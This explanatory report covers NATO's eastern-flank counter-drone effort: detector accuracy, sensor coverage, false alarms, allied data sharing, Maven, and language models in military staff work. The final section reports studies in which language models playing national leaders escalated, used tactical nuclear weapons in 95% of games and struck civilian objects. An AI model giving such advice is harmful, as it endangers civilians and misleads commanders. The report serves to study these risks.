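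A single detection gives little information about a drone's position or heading. Tracking software predicts the drone's next position from its last known position and speed. If a new detection appears close to the prediction, the software adds it to the track, and after several misses in a row it drops the track. Acoustic systems locate a drone by comparing the slightly different times at which its sound reaches each microphone. According to Unmanned Airspace, the Ukrainian system calculates a drone's position, direction and speed from several sensors in this way.

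Fusion combines tracks from different kinds of sensor. If a radar and a group of microphones detect something at the same place, moving at the same speed, the software merges the detections and assigns a higher probability that the object is real. The radar measures the distance accurately, and the microphones help identify the engine type. The result is a labelled track, for example "propeller drone, 90% confidence, heading west at 170 kilometres per hour", which an officer can act on or pass to a neighbouring country.

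### How detectors perform in unfamiliar conditions

Detectors usually score very well on recordings that resemble their training data. *A Multiclass Acoustic Dataset and Interactive Tool for Analyzing Drone Signatures* cites a detector that found over 98% of drones with a false-alarm rate of 1.28%, but the recordings were clean and contained only two similar models, both hovering. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) cites radio detectors with accuracies above 95%. A border has many types of drone, varied weather and plenty of other noise, so studies that test a detector on data unlike its training data are more useful.

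Reuter and colleagues trained their detector mainly on their own recordings, totalling 71 hours of drones and 380 hours of background noise, split between training and testing. They set the threshold so that 1% of the background clips would cause a false alarm. The version that performed best on unfamiliar data found 92% of drone sounds in new recordings from the same equipment. It found an average of 82.5% in recordings from other places and microphones, and 66% in the hardest set. Distance mattered even more. The detector found about 99% of drone sounds within 50 metres, roughly half between 100 and 150 metres, and almost none beyond 200 metres.

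In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) tried to detect small drones with microphones about a metre above the ground. They used more than 300,000 nine-second wartime recordings from Zvook, a Ukrainian company that runs an acoustic network. On the winter recordings used to tune the models, the best combination found 97% of the drones. On spring recordings from combat zones, in places new to the software, it found 74%. The detection rate of Zvook's existing model fell further, from 94% to 60%. The researchers have ties to Zvook, but the result is unfavourable to the company, and the test was unusually realistic.

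Radio detectors can also mistake a remote controller for a connected drone. Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026), in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, tested three commercial drones in 20 rounds of measurements. Their detector distinguished a connected drone from background radio noise with 99.2% accuracy. But when they switched on the remote controllers and left the drones off, it wrongly reported a connected drone in 30 of 60 scans. A stricter version, also trained on such scans, cut these errors to 5%, but it confirmed only 40% of the real connections and gave no decision on 42% of all scans. The equipment stood indoors, about two metres from the receivers, which should have made the task easier than at a border. *Curated Wireless Datasets for Aerial Network Research* (2025) reports 96.3% accuracy in identifying drones by radio when the signal was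 strong, and lower accuracy as the signal weakened, as it does when a drone flies away.

The tests differ, so their percentages can't be compared directly. But in both acoustic studies, the share of drones detected fell by 10 to 35 percentage points in new conditions. Any detection rate a manufacturer quotes for the eastern flank should be treated as too high by a similar amount until someone has tested the product there in both winter and summer.

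### How many sensors a border needs

The number of sensors needed depends heavily on their range. A sensor that detects drones within a radius of r kilometres covers 2r kilometres of border, so a single line along 3,500 kilometres needs 3,500/(2r) sensors. That is 700 sensors at a radius of 2.5 kilometres and 350 at five kilometres, the longest detection range for Shaheds that the manufacturer gives in the NextGen Defense report. At 150 metres, about the limit of the Fraunhofer detector, the line needs more than 11,600. These figures are illustrative, and real borders twist and run through forests and lakes.

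A single line of sensors whose circles only touch would also be a poor design, because a drone crossing where two circles meet would be in range for just an instant, and one broken sensor would leave a gap five kilometres wide. If NATO instead placed the sensors 2.5 kilometres apart, it would need 1,400 of them, but every point on the line would be within range of at least two, and the covered strip would be at least 4.3 kilometres deep. A drone flying at 180 kilometres per hour would need almost a minute and a half to cross it, which is enough time to build a track. At $1,000 each, the sensors would cost $1.4 million, excluding masts, communications and maintenance. Cheap microphones are therefore an attractive way to detect loud drones along a whole border, but detecting quiet drones would require dense clusters of microphones around the places that most need protection.

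### The problem of false alarms

Because intruders are rare, even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 700 sensors each classify what they pick up once a minute, or about one million times a day in total. If the software wrongly reports a drone 0.1% of the time, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. If five real drones cross the border that day and the software finds them all, only about one alarm in 200 is genuine. Officers who have to check every alarm would soon stop taking them seriously.

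The Fraunhofer detector is much further from what a border needs. Its 1% error rate applies to every second of sound, so a single microphone would raise about 36 false alarms an hour. Reuter and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably too many for a system that uses only sound, and suggest merging detections over time or combining them with data from other sensors.

Requiring two sensors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. If each is wrong 0.1% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong once in a million classifications, so the 1,000 daily false alarms fall to one. But both sensors also have to detect the real drones. If each independently finds 90% of them, the two agree on only 81%.

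In practice, errors are rarely independent. Two microphones near the same village pick up the same chainsaw and run the same software. In tests on everyday noises, Reuter and colleagues' detector mistook about 17% of washing-machine sounds, 16% of chainsaw sounds and 14% of insect sounds for drones. If each error by one sensor has a 10% chance of being repeated by the other, the million classifications produce 100 false alarms instead of one, and at 50% they produce 500.

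Pairing different kinds of sensor reduces this overlap. A bird may look like a drone on radar, but it makes no engine noise. A chainsaw may sound like a drone, but it produces no radar track crossing the border at 170 kilometres per hour. However, a storm can degrade microphones, cameras and radar together, and all three will correctly detect a hobbyist's drone that poses no threat.

### Ukraine's acoustic network

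Ukraine has been testing a nationwide network of cheap microphones for years. Two Ukrainian engineers began the project that became Sky Fortress in 2022, after Russian cruise missiles flew through gaps in low-altitude radar coverage. *Mobility Matters* (Davis, 2024), an article in a US Army air-defence journal, describes the early sensor as a box about 30 centimetres square containing an ordinary Android phone and a backup battery. A dish the size of a satellite-television antenna focused sound on the microphone, much as larger acoustic mirrors did before radar was invented. Each sensor cost just over $500 to make, and crews mounted them on mobile-phone towers and similar structures.

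The network alerts soldiers in pickup trucks, who drive towards the drone's path and shoot it down with machine guns. The network had almost 10,000 sensors by July 2024, according to Defense One's *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024). UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress* later put the number at 14,000 and quoted an engineer on the programme as saying NATO had committed money for 15,000 more. Spread evenly over the territory Ukraine controls, 14,000 sensors would be about six kilometres apart, close enough for more than one to detect most Shaheds.

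The performance claims should be treated with caution. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reports that the network helped to intercept 80 of 84 drones in one attack, but one attack is not enough to establish the average. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Team 6 Acoustic Lily Pads Final Report* (2024) gives a detection rate of 99.6%. Calculating such a rate requires counting the drones that the sensors missed, which is difficult in a war. Davis writes that the software reached a false-positive rate of zero, which is hard to believe for an acoustic network covering a whole country. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from NATO's assistance command for Ukraine, repeats several of these figures, but it cites the same press reports and so adds little independent confirmation. It also warns that decoys and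 cyberattacks could defeat the network.

A more modest figure from UNITED24 Media is probably a better guide. About 20% of the targets entering Ukrainian airspace are tracked by sound alone, which suggests that the microphones fill gaps in radar coverage without replacing radar. When Russia altered the sound of its drones to counter the system, accuracy fell by only 3%, Davis reports, and the developers restored it by retraining the software on the new sound.

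Lithuania is now testing Ukraine's Sky Fortress detection system on NATO territory. Daily Baltic's *Lithuania tests Ukrainian SkyFortress drone detection system* (2026) reported on 2 October that a trial version would classify objects by sound or radio signals, using libraries of known signatures. The contract also covers training. In *A closer look at Lithuania’s Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system*, Kaszeta (2026) writes that Lithuania wants the system to detect cruise missiles as well as drones. Romania has also tested it.

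Ukraine's success may not transfer fully. On a night when Russia launches 400 drones, an alarm is likely to be real, and soldiers lose little by driving out to check. On a quiet night in Lithuania, almost every alarm would be false at the same error rate. Baltic officers also often can't assume, as Ukrainian crews can, that a Shahed approaching from Russia is hostile.

### Telling whose drone it is

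A detector may correctly recognise a long-range propeller drone without showing whose it is. Vilhurin and colleagues used recordings in which Shaheds and other long-range drones formed a single category. Airliners and many civilian drones broadcast their identity, and allied military aircraft answer coded radio signals. A stray Ukrainian drone does neither, so officers have to infer its origin from its course, its speed and what they know about that night's attacks.

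Even a drone's course can be misleading. On 18 October 2026 a drone flew into Lithuania from Poland, an ally, and exploded near the village of Juodžioniai, damaging a car. Lithuania's prime minister, Mindaugas Sinkevičius, said it was Ukrainian and carried explosives. A rule that treated only arrivals from Russia or Belarus as suspicious would have missed it, and correctly labelling it "friendly" would not have reduced the danger to people below.

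Intent is even harder to judge from a screen. European Security & Defence lists a deliberate test of air defences, a careless flight plan and a technical fault among the possible causes of Russian incursions, and all three can produce the same track. Investigators may learn more from the wreckage, but only after someone has had to decide whether to shoot.

Officials sometimes cannot tell how many drones they are dealing with. In September 2026, one drone flew through Lithuanian airspace and one turned up near the Polish coast. Intelligence officials from both countries tried to work out whether they were the same drone, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania aims to deploy integrated anti-drone system by mid-2027* (2026). Polish investigators examined the wreck slowly because they initially feared a booby trap. An unbroken track from Lithuania's sensors to Poland's could have shown whether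 it was the same drone while it was still in the air.

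## Sharing the data between countries

Lithuania and Poland can't follow a drone across their border on one screen without connecting systems that they bought separately and protect under separate secrecy rules. In November 2025 Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, said the alliance already had enough sensors to track many air threats, but that their data sat in incompatible systems that could not exchange it in real time, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *NATO official*. Lithuania has since reported gaps in its own coverage, which suggests he was too optimistic about the sensors, but his complaint about incompatible systems is better supported.

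### Closed interfaces and national secrecy rules

A radar's interface is the set of commands and data formats that other software uses to work with it. Many manufacturers keep theirs closed, so an army needs the manufacturer's help to connect a new weapon to an old radar. In May 2026 the US Army brought companies to Fort Carson, Colorado, for Operation Jailbreak, an event to open their interfaces. More than 50 companies opened over 70 systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* (2026). Alex Miller, the army's chief technology officer, compared the old arrangement to a home where every appliance needs its own adapter. Soldiers had been gathering information by hand from eight or nine screens.

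All that equipment served a single army. In *U.S. Army air defenders in Europe talk the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*, Watkins (2026) quoted Maj. Ben Johnston, a British planner in the US Army's air-defence command in Europe, as saying, "Joint is hard, multinational is much harder." By "joint" he meant cooperation between the services of one country. Countries also differ in language and in how fully they meet shared technical standards.

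Secrecy rules add a separate obstacle. Riedenstein, Echikson and Landrum (2025), writing for CEPA, an American think tank, describe allies that are moving military data to the cloud (remote data centres) but often choose national companies to run it. France picked Thales, Germany picked Arvato, and Italy asked Leonardo to study the idea. Even close partners struggle to connect such systems. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the AUKUS defence pact, have no common standard for certifying that a system handles data safely. As a result, they cannot exchange even data of the lowest security level, and their staff cannot work on the same document.

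Data can also be divided within a country. Estonia's border guard tracks low-flying objects near the frontier, while its air force runs the long-range radars that feed NATO's air defence, according to NCIA, NATO's communications agency. The two systems are meant to complement each other, but a small drone might appear on only one of them.

### The data backbone

The initiative plans to share data through the data backbone, which officials describe as a "digital 'nervous system'", TechRadar reported. The backbone is supposed to connect sensors and drones with satellites and the allies' own information systems. American and European engineers who tested it in June 2026 compared the existing arrangement to a telephone switchboard, where someone has to connect each pair of systems separately, and the backbone to a radio channel that each user joins once.

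As the number of systems grows, linking them pair by pair soon takes many more connections than joining each one to a common network. Each of n systems has n − 1 possible partners, and every link serves two systems, so the pairwise method takes n(n − 1)/2 links. For 1,000 systems, that is 499,500 links, compared with 1,000 connections to a common network. Adding one more radar would take another 1,000 pairwise links or one more connection to the network.

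The comparison overstates the saving somewhat. Most systems never need to exchange data with most others, and engineers can reuse the same link for every radar of one model. If the 1,000 systems came in 40 types, engineers would need 780 translators to connect every pair of types, but only 40 to connect each type to the network. The saving is still large, but it depends on a shared message format. A Lithuanian radar converts its data into that format once, and any authorised system can then receive, for example, all drone tracks within 50 kilometres of a given town.

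Each country would keep its data in its own "sovereign cloud" and pass on what another country needs to engage a target, the initiative's lead planner, Lt. Col. Sam Rosenberg, told Manea. On 3 December 2026, Maj. Gen. Christopher Norrie, the acting commander of US Army Europe and Africa, called the planned network a "self-healing, identity-based data fabric" (DeCamp, 2026, *US Army Working To Establish Data-Sharing ‘Kill Web’ Across NATO’s Eastern Flank*). "Self-healing" normally means that a network finds new routes when it loses some of its nodes, the computers and radios that pass data along. "Identity-based" means that it checks who or what is requesting data before releasing any, even to a device already connected. Norrie also wants nodes to keep working when they are cut off from the rest.

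Much of this is still a goal. In May, Brig. Chris Gent of LANDCOM described the data backbone as "in design and development". In *US Army officials want unique 'data backbone' to power NATO eastern defense*, published on 7 December, Adamowski (2026) was still reporting what the backbone "could" allow the allies to do.

### One detection, step by step

Gent gave Rozouvan the example of a microphone that detects a drone in an ally's airspace. Someone then has to decide what to do with the raw data, process it, pass it to another country, possibly a neighbor, and respond in time, and each step can fail in a different way.

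A microphone that records 16,000 samples a second at 16 bits each produces 256 kilobits of raw sound per second. A mobile-phone mast can carry that easily, but a military radio network under attack may not be able to. If a processor beside the microphone recognises the drone itself, it can send a 200-byte report every second instead, which needs 1/160 of the capacity, but the people who receive the report can't check it against the sound. Data-protection law can also limit sharing, because a microphone near a village may pick up conversations. A Dutch military official told CEPA that tank crews in training have to switch off their vehicles' smart functions whenever they meet pedestrians, because of civilian data-protection rules.

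Processing turns the sound into a position, a time and a type of drone. A drone flying at 180 kilometres per hour travels half a kilometre in ten seconds, so small errors in timing matter. If one country stamps its reports with the time of detection and its neighbour uses the time the report arrives, software may show one drone as two.

The report's owner has to release it before it can be sent to another country. A computer can do this immediately if governments have already agreed to share that type of data, such as all drone tracks near the border. Otherwise, an officer has to check the report's classification and decide whether to release it. Sharing also fails if the data link between the countries is down.

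The response depends on how recent and accurate the track is. A position ten seconds old may be enough to point a gun crew in the right direction, but guiding an interceptor usually requires much more frequent updates. The receiving country also needs a gun, interceptor or other effector within range and permission to use it. Gent told C4ISRNet that differences in national permissions remain a hurdle.

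Suppose processing the data takes five seconds, sending it takes two, an officer's decision takes 30 and the launch takes 20. The drone flies just under three kilometres in that time. If approving the data's release takes another five minutes, the drone flies almost 18 kilometres. The Rēzekne fuel depot in Latvia was only about 13 minutes' flight from the border at this speed. Faster software would save little unless governments settled the release rules beforehand.

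### The Wiesbaden hackathon

Engineers first tested the backbone with several countries from 15 to 18 June 2026, at a US base in Wiesbaden. A team at US Army Europe and Africa had built it over the previous six months. Soldiers from Finland, Lithuania, Italy and other countries connected to it with help from companies, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. Capt. Bennett Hellman, a US machine-learning engineer, said the group had taken in Lithuanian radar data "within one week" and sent it to the Finnish equipment that platoon leaders would use. By that Friday, six countries had joined the United States on the network. Hellman said it would keep running permanently for tests and exercises.

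Sharing radar data between Lithuania and Finland was real progress, because the two countries use different equipment and don't share a border, and connecting two such systems can take months. The result partly supports Goffus, who called the incompatibility "a cultural, a process and a policy problem" rather than a technical one. If engineers can move radar data between two armies in a week once their governments allow it, permission was probably the larger obstacle.

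But the engineers were working side by side on a secure base, and nobody was trying to stop them. Hellman did not say how long a radar detection in Lithuania took to appear on a Finnish screen, or how many tracks the network carried. Sending data to a platoon leader's device is also easier than giving a weapon a track it can fire on, which NATO planned to attempt between two countries by the end of the year.

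### Digital Shield in Estonia

Two exercises in Estonia came closer to field conditions. In early November 2025, Estonian forces and the US Army's air-defence command held the five-day exercise Digital Shield 1.0 in Tallinn. The fullest account, published by ASDNews, comes from Anduril, the American defence company whose Lattice software joined the systems. Within 48 hours of arriving, its engineers had set up portable computing kits and linked them through the cloud. They connected two Estonian radars, Sky Fortress microphones and a commercial drone-tracking feed. Operators at the radar sites, at Estonia's air-control centre and on the US Army's data team in Europe could then see the same tracks.

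Anduril says this work, including certification, normally takes months. The speed is impressive, but approving a temporary network for five days is easier than certifying one for permanent use. The company also wrote that the network kept data moving when links were "jammed, weak, or cut off", but it gave no figures and did not explain whether anyone had jammed the links. It described the result as real-time data fusion, yet listed automated fusion among the additions planned for later exercises. That list also included effectors, so the first exercise probably connected sensors and screens but no weapons.

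Digital Shield 2.0 added weapons on 5 March 2026, at Rutja on Estonia's northern coast. Command centres collected the sensor data and forwarded it to crews of CV90 armoured vehicles and Piorun shoulder-launched missiles, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Estonia, US and allies test remotely coordinated C-UAS*. The Estonian forces compared the set-up to Delta, the network that Ukraine's army uses to share battlefield data. They also tried three types of interceptor drone and a small missile, IonStrike. Officials told NextGen Defense (2026) that one operator could detect a drone, identify it and launch an interceptor remotely, possibly from outside Estonia. They expected it to take several more weeks to months before all the systems were in full use.

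According to a US Army photo caption by Watkins (2026) in *Digital Shield 2.0 strengthens allied air defense data integration in Estonia*, the exercise "validated secure, rapid sharing of air surveillance data" under realistic conditions and included Estonia's first live firing with a digitally controlled interceptor. Garcia (2026) reported in *US, Estonian forces strengthen counter-drone capabilities at Digital Shield 2026* that participants also worked through simulated cyber disruption. The claim of validation is hard to assess, because none of these accounts gives the number of target drones, the share that crews detected or hit, the delay between sensor and weapon, or the effect of the simulated disruption. The sensors and weapons were all in Estonia, so the exercise did not test whether two European governments could pass target data to each other. Garcia quoted an American planner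 as saying that the exercises take place every 90 days, although about four months separated the first two.

Neither exercise approached the scale of a border network. The largest load in the published trials came from Arcane Thunder 26, an American-led exercise in California in April 2026. *From the Rubicon to the Cloud* (Carroll, 2026) reports that operators there simulated swarms of 200 and then 500 drones on a network of radios and cloud servers while a headquarters in Germany watched in near real time. The simulated drones were computer-generated position reports. At 200 bytes a second each, 500 of them would take up about as much capacity as three microphones streaming raw sound. A real swarm would also produce contradictory detections from many sensors, which are much harder to sort out than 500 clean positions are to display.

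At another exercise, Baltic Trust 26, NCIA took more useful measurements, including detection speed, data accuracy and how continuously systems could track a target. Taking these measurements across a border and under jamming would be more informative than another demonstration.

### Who sets the common standards

Work on technical standards for the initiative was only in its early stages in July 2026, according to Rosenberg. NATO has standardised equipment since 1951, with mixed success. Its members sent Ukraine 14 types of howitzer, for example. A former American officer told CEPA that agreeing on a standard takes about two years, by which time the technology may have changed, and NATO cannot force members to follow the standard.

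The US Army is trying to get the same result through its purchases. Its acquisition chief, Brent Ingraham, said future contracts would require companies to document their interfaces. On 16 June 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll led the signing of a statement of intent to open an American online marketplace for counter-drone equipment to allies. Representatives of nine allies, including Poland and Lithuania, were present, according to Watkins (2026), in *Army secretary highlights UAS marketplace, acquisition reform at Eurosatory 2026*. Hellman said a company that connects its product to the backbone once could sell it across Europe. He called the architecture open-source, meaning anyone can inspect and reuse the code.

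This could work faster than a committee, because a company that refuses to connect would lose customers. It would also give the US Army great influence over the format European equipment has to use. Europe has its own projects. Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *EU project to link battlefield sensors advances after 8-nation live test* that an EU effort led by Thales held a live test with eight countries. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) runs a separate programme, LCI-X, which tests in three-month cycles whether national and NATO counter-drone systems can work together. These efforts may converge on compatible formats. If they don't, the allies will have to translate between several common networks.

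### Jamming, cyberattack and false data

Russia would try to break the network at the start of an attack. Rosenberg listed resistance to electronic warfare among the remaining gaps, though he considered it a solvable engineering problem. Part of the solution is a mesh, in which every radio can relay messages for the others, so a message can take another route if one radio fails. This helps much less against a jammer strong enough to drown out every radio in an area. Buried fibre-optic cable is immune to radio jamming, but it ties a unit to one place and saboteurs can cut it.

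A unit that loses every link should still be able to use its own sensors and weapons, which is the purpose of Norrie's isolated nodes. It would lose its neighbours' warnings and be roughly as well off as it was before the backbone existed. That is tolerable if crews practise for it and no vital function is located elsewhere. Maj. Tõnis Pärn of the Estonian Air Force told reporters that the aim is to bring all of Estonia's new counter-drone equipment into "a single, centrally controlled system". Central control helps avoid sending three interceptors after one drone, but it also gives an attacker a more valuable target, so the designers will need backup command posts that can take over.

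Sharing a network may make cyberattacks harder to contain, because a weakness in one country's systems can expose the others. In 2017 Russian military intelligence hid destructive software, later called NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion. The initiative's planners want to deliver software updates in weeks, not years. Faster updates close security holes sooner, but they leave less time to check each update for tampering. Identity checks can limit how far an intruder gets, unless the intruder has stolen a trusted user's identity.

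False data could do damage even if nobody hacks the network. Someone could play a recording of a Shahed drone next to a border microphone, and the network would pass the resulting alarm to several countries. Encryption would not prevent this, because the alarm comes from a genuine sensor. As with ordinary false alarms, the best defence is to check the alarm against a second kind of sensor.

Even accurate data can mislead if software counts the same report more than once. Suppose an Estonian sensor, starting from even odds, gives a 70% probability that an object is a drone. Latvia receives the report and forwards it under its own name. Software that mistakes the forwarded copy for an independent detection squares the 7-to-3 odds and arrives at 84%. Counting the report a third time raises the figure to 93% without any new evidence. Each report therefore has to carry a record of the sensor that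 produced it, and every country has to keep that record when it forwards the report. The record would also let operators remove all data from a sensor they no longer trust.

### Trust between allies and reliance on the United States

NATO allies don't trust each other equally. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada share intelligence extensively with Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes group, while other NATO members have no comparable arrangement. Allies have reason to be cautious about sharing radar data, because anyone who collects a country's radar tracks for several months can work out where its coverage is poor. A leak in one country could therefore expose another's blind spots.

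Letting each country control its own data makes it easier for governments to join, but the resulting gaps can mislead. If Lithuania has not released its tracks, an officer in Poland might see an empty screen and conclude that the sky over Lithuania is clear. A well-designed display would mark areas where data is missing or withheld. Governments could also agree to automatically share a narrow set of data, such as the position, speed and type of any drone near the border, and withhold the rest.

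The allies also depend heavily on American technology. American soldiers built the backbone, Anduril's software ran the first Digital Shield exercise, and Palantir, another American company, makes the Maven Smart System that commanders use to combine military data. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2025) describes commercial cloud services as the "default path" for the initiative's data, and American companies dominate that market. Riedenstein, Echikson and Landrum found that some European governments now hesitate to give these companies sensitive data. Their report still recommends moving military data to the cloud. Microsoft, which sells cloud services, supported its publication.

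Rosenberg acknowledged that NATO's way of fighting still relies heavily on American intelligence, satellites and command systems. He pointed out that the units in the uncrewed zone would be largely European and that the initiative gives Europeans a way to take on more of their own defence. Open-source code and national clouds would help them do so. If Washington withdrew its support, the allies could legally keep using and changing the code, but they would need their own servers, engineers and security keys to run it. A good test would be for Lithuania and Poland to exchange live tracks with every American-run server switched off, but no published account of the hackathon or the Digital Shield exercises describes such a test.

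## Software that sorts the data and advises commanders

Once the allies pool their data, someone has to find the few important reports among thousands and decide how to respond. The EFDI's planners want software to do most of the sorting and suggest a response, which a commander can accept or reject. The main program for this is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Officials are also adding large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can summarise reports and draft plans but sometimes invent facts.

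### How the software would handle an armoured column

The internal papers that BILD obtained use a Russian armoured column as an example. In The Next Web's account of the papers, a drone spots the column and the system checks the sighting against satellite images, radar and ground sensors. A commander then picks a drone, artillery or a rocket launcher, depending on the range and the target's value. *NATO's Secret Plan Against Putin*, Nasha Niva's account of the papers, adds that all member countries would receive the analysis at the same time, so commanders could see which country was best placed to respond.

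The software performs four functions here, and it can get any of them wrong. Object recognition labels what is in a picture. A neural network trained on labelled images might report ten tanks on a road, with a probability for each. Fusion combines that report with data from other sensors, as it does for small drones. If ground sensors register heavy vehicles on the same road, the tanks are more likely to be real. A satellite image may be hours old, so it could show that tanks have left their base, but probably not where they are now.

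The order in which the software ranks targets depends on a judgement that someone made earlier, perhaps in peacetime, about how much each type of target matters. Suppose a commander's staff give each tank 10 points and each rocket launcher 30. Ten tanks that are 90% likely to be real score 90, while four suspected launchers at 60% score 72, so the tanks come first. If the staff had given each launcher 40 points, the launchers would score 96 and come first.

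The software also recommends which weapon to use against a target. If the target is 30 kilometres away, the software rules out a howitzer with a range of 25 kilometres and compares the remaining weapons by cost, speed and chance of success. The commander may still have a good reason to refuse the top suggestion, such as needing to save rockets for the next day.

In the older kill chain, people did these jobs one after another. Suppose analysts take 20 minutes to check the drone's report, headquarters takes ten to find an available battery, the commander takes five to decide, and headquarters takes another five to send the order. In those 40 minutes, a column moving at 30 kilometres per hour covers 20 kilometres. If software cuts the checking, searching and sending to a minute each, the total falls to eight minutes and the column covers four kilometres.

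These timings are invented, but they illustrate where the saving comes from. The commander's decision rises from an eighth of the total time to more than half, which suggests it would become the obvious place to look for further savings.

### Maven's origin and NATO's purchase

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017, initially to find objects in drone footage automatically. Google was the first contractor but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, and the contract's ceiling later rose to almost $1.3 billion, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. By September 2026 the software had replaced "six, eight, ten" American data systems, according to the military's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

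NATO completed the purchase of its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025, only six months after outlining what it needed, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). It held no competition. A representative of SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters, told Janes that nine member countries were already using Maven. The NATO version reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and it may now run on the alliance's classified network. The milestone means the software met its technical requirements, but it doesn't show how well staff use it.

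Maven takes in data from satellites, radars and other sensors, along with information from the allies about their own forces. It displays where NATO's units are and how Russian troops are moving, warns of weak points in the alliance's defences and suggests which units to move. It can also identify targets. The Times, in a July 2026 article translated by the Russian state-run site InoSMI, gave the example that Maven would detect the movement if Russia sent soldiers from its 76th Guards Air Assault Division closer to Estonia.

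Soldiers can also build their own applications inside Maven. They had made nearly 50 by mid-2026, AFCEA reported, and Task Force Maven, the eight-person team that runs the programme at SHAPE, had connected 15 other systems in under a year. According to NCIA (2025), the winning entry at the team's first hackathon, in November 2025, was a tool to help staff detect drones, sort them by urgency and decide how to respond.

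*Melting the frozen middle* (Forces News, 30 November 2026) reported that all 32 allies have access to Maven through NATO. Not all of them have bought it for their own forces. Poland signed a contract in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). Germany and France have declined to buy it.

The Next Web calls Maven the "AI brain" of the EFDI. Costanza, of the US Army's V Corps, described it more modestly to Defense News in 2025, saying the US Army and its NATO partners were bringing Maven in "to streamline how we use data".

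### What is known about its speed and accuracy

Most published figures concern speed. The Times reported that Maven cuts response times from hours to minutes. AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025), citing the Financial Times, says Maven lets 20 to 50 soldiers do analysis that once took hundreds or thousands. AFCEA mentions reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds, but planners had probably chosen many of the targets beforehand, and several teams would have worked in parallel.

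Figures on accuracy are rarer and less favorable. In 2024 Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% for Maven in snow. One targeting officer told Manson that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it, or one every two minutes.

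Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so these error rates are probably out of date. But snow covers much of the eastern flank for months each year, and NATO's announcements of the purchase and of the June milestone give no newer error rate. Until someone publishes one, claims about speed should count for little, because hitting the wrong target is worse than striking slowly.

### Language models in staff work

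Brig. Chris Gent confirmed to Rozouvan in May 2026 that officers and engineers were building language models into the EFDI's chain from sensor to response. He did not say what the models would do. NATO's version of Maven can run models from several companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta.

In the most detailed account, published by DVIDS, a V Corps artillery battalion was trying in February 2026 to add a language model to the military decision-making process, the US Army's standard planning procedure. In this procedure, a staff studies its orders, the enemy and the terrain, develops several possible courses of action, compares them and recommends one to the commander. The battalion wanted the model to point out blind spots and improve the analysis of terrain and supplies. Maj. Rafael Chico-Lugo, who leads the corps's work on AI for decision-making, also wanted it to turn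 notes from different staff sections into structured briefings and exchange data with Maven. The article gives no results.

These jobs carry different risks. An officer who knows the unit may notice if a model leaves a fuel convoy out of a summary, but if the model invents a bridge that can carry tanks, the mistake could affect every course of action that follows. The two-way link with Maven could make this worse, because an invented fact might enter the shared picture and later be mistaken for confirmed information. Designers can reduce the risk by making the model link each statement to a dated report and mark its own text as machine-written.

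Exercises are a safer place to start. SHAPE reported that NATO used Maven during Steadfast Deterrence 2026 to automate scenario writing and the opposing force's responses. In November, Task Force Maven's director, Col. Arnel David, led the alliance's first AI wargaming experiment at Oxford Brookes University. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) also lists wargaming as a use, but its authors got the list by asking Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, so it is weak evidence that language models work for wargaming. The paper cites earlier research that recommends using language models only to assist human operators.

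Officers could also learn the wrong lessons from an exercise if the AI opponent simulates a more reckless Russia than the real one.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on many choices, but the models tended to be more aggressive, and the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

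In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three later models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to back down. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never made concessions or withdrew.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examined the choice of targets, which is closer to Maven's work. It ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Every model attacked some civilian objects, but Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. In a system that can run many companies' models, replacing one with another could therefore change the advice even if the screen looked the same.

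Models can also be inconsistent and biased. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a study in which models changed their decisions when researchers reworded a crisis or ran it again unchanged. It also cites a test based on UN Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. NATO officers may share this bias, which would make them less likely to notice it in an analysis of Russian intentions. Staff could partly guard against both problems by running the same question many times, removing the countries' names in some runs, and treating differences between the answers as a warning.

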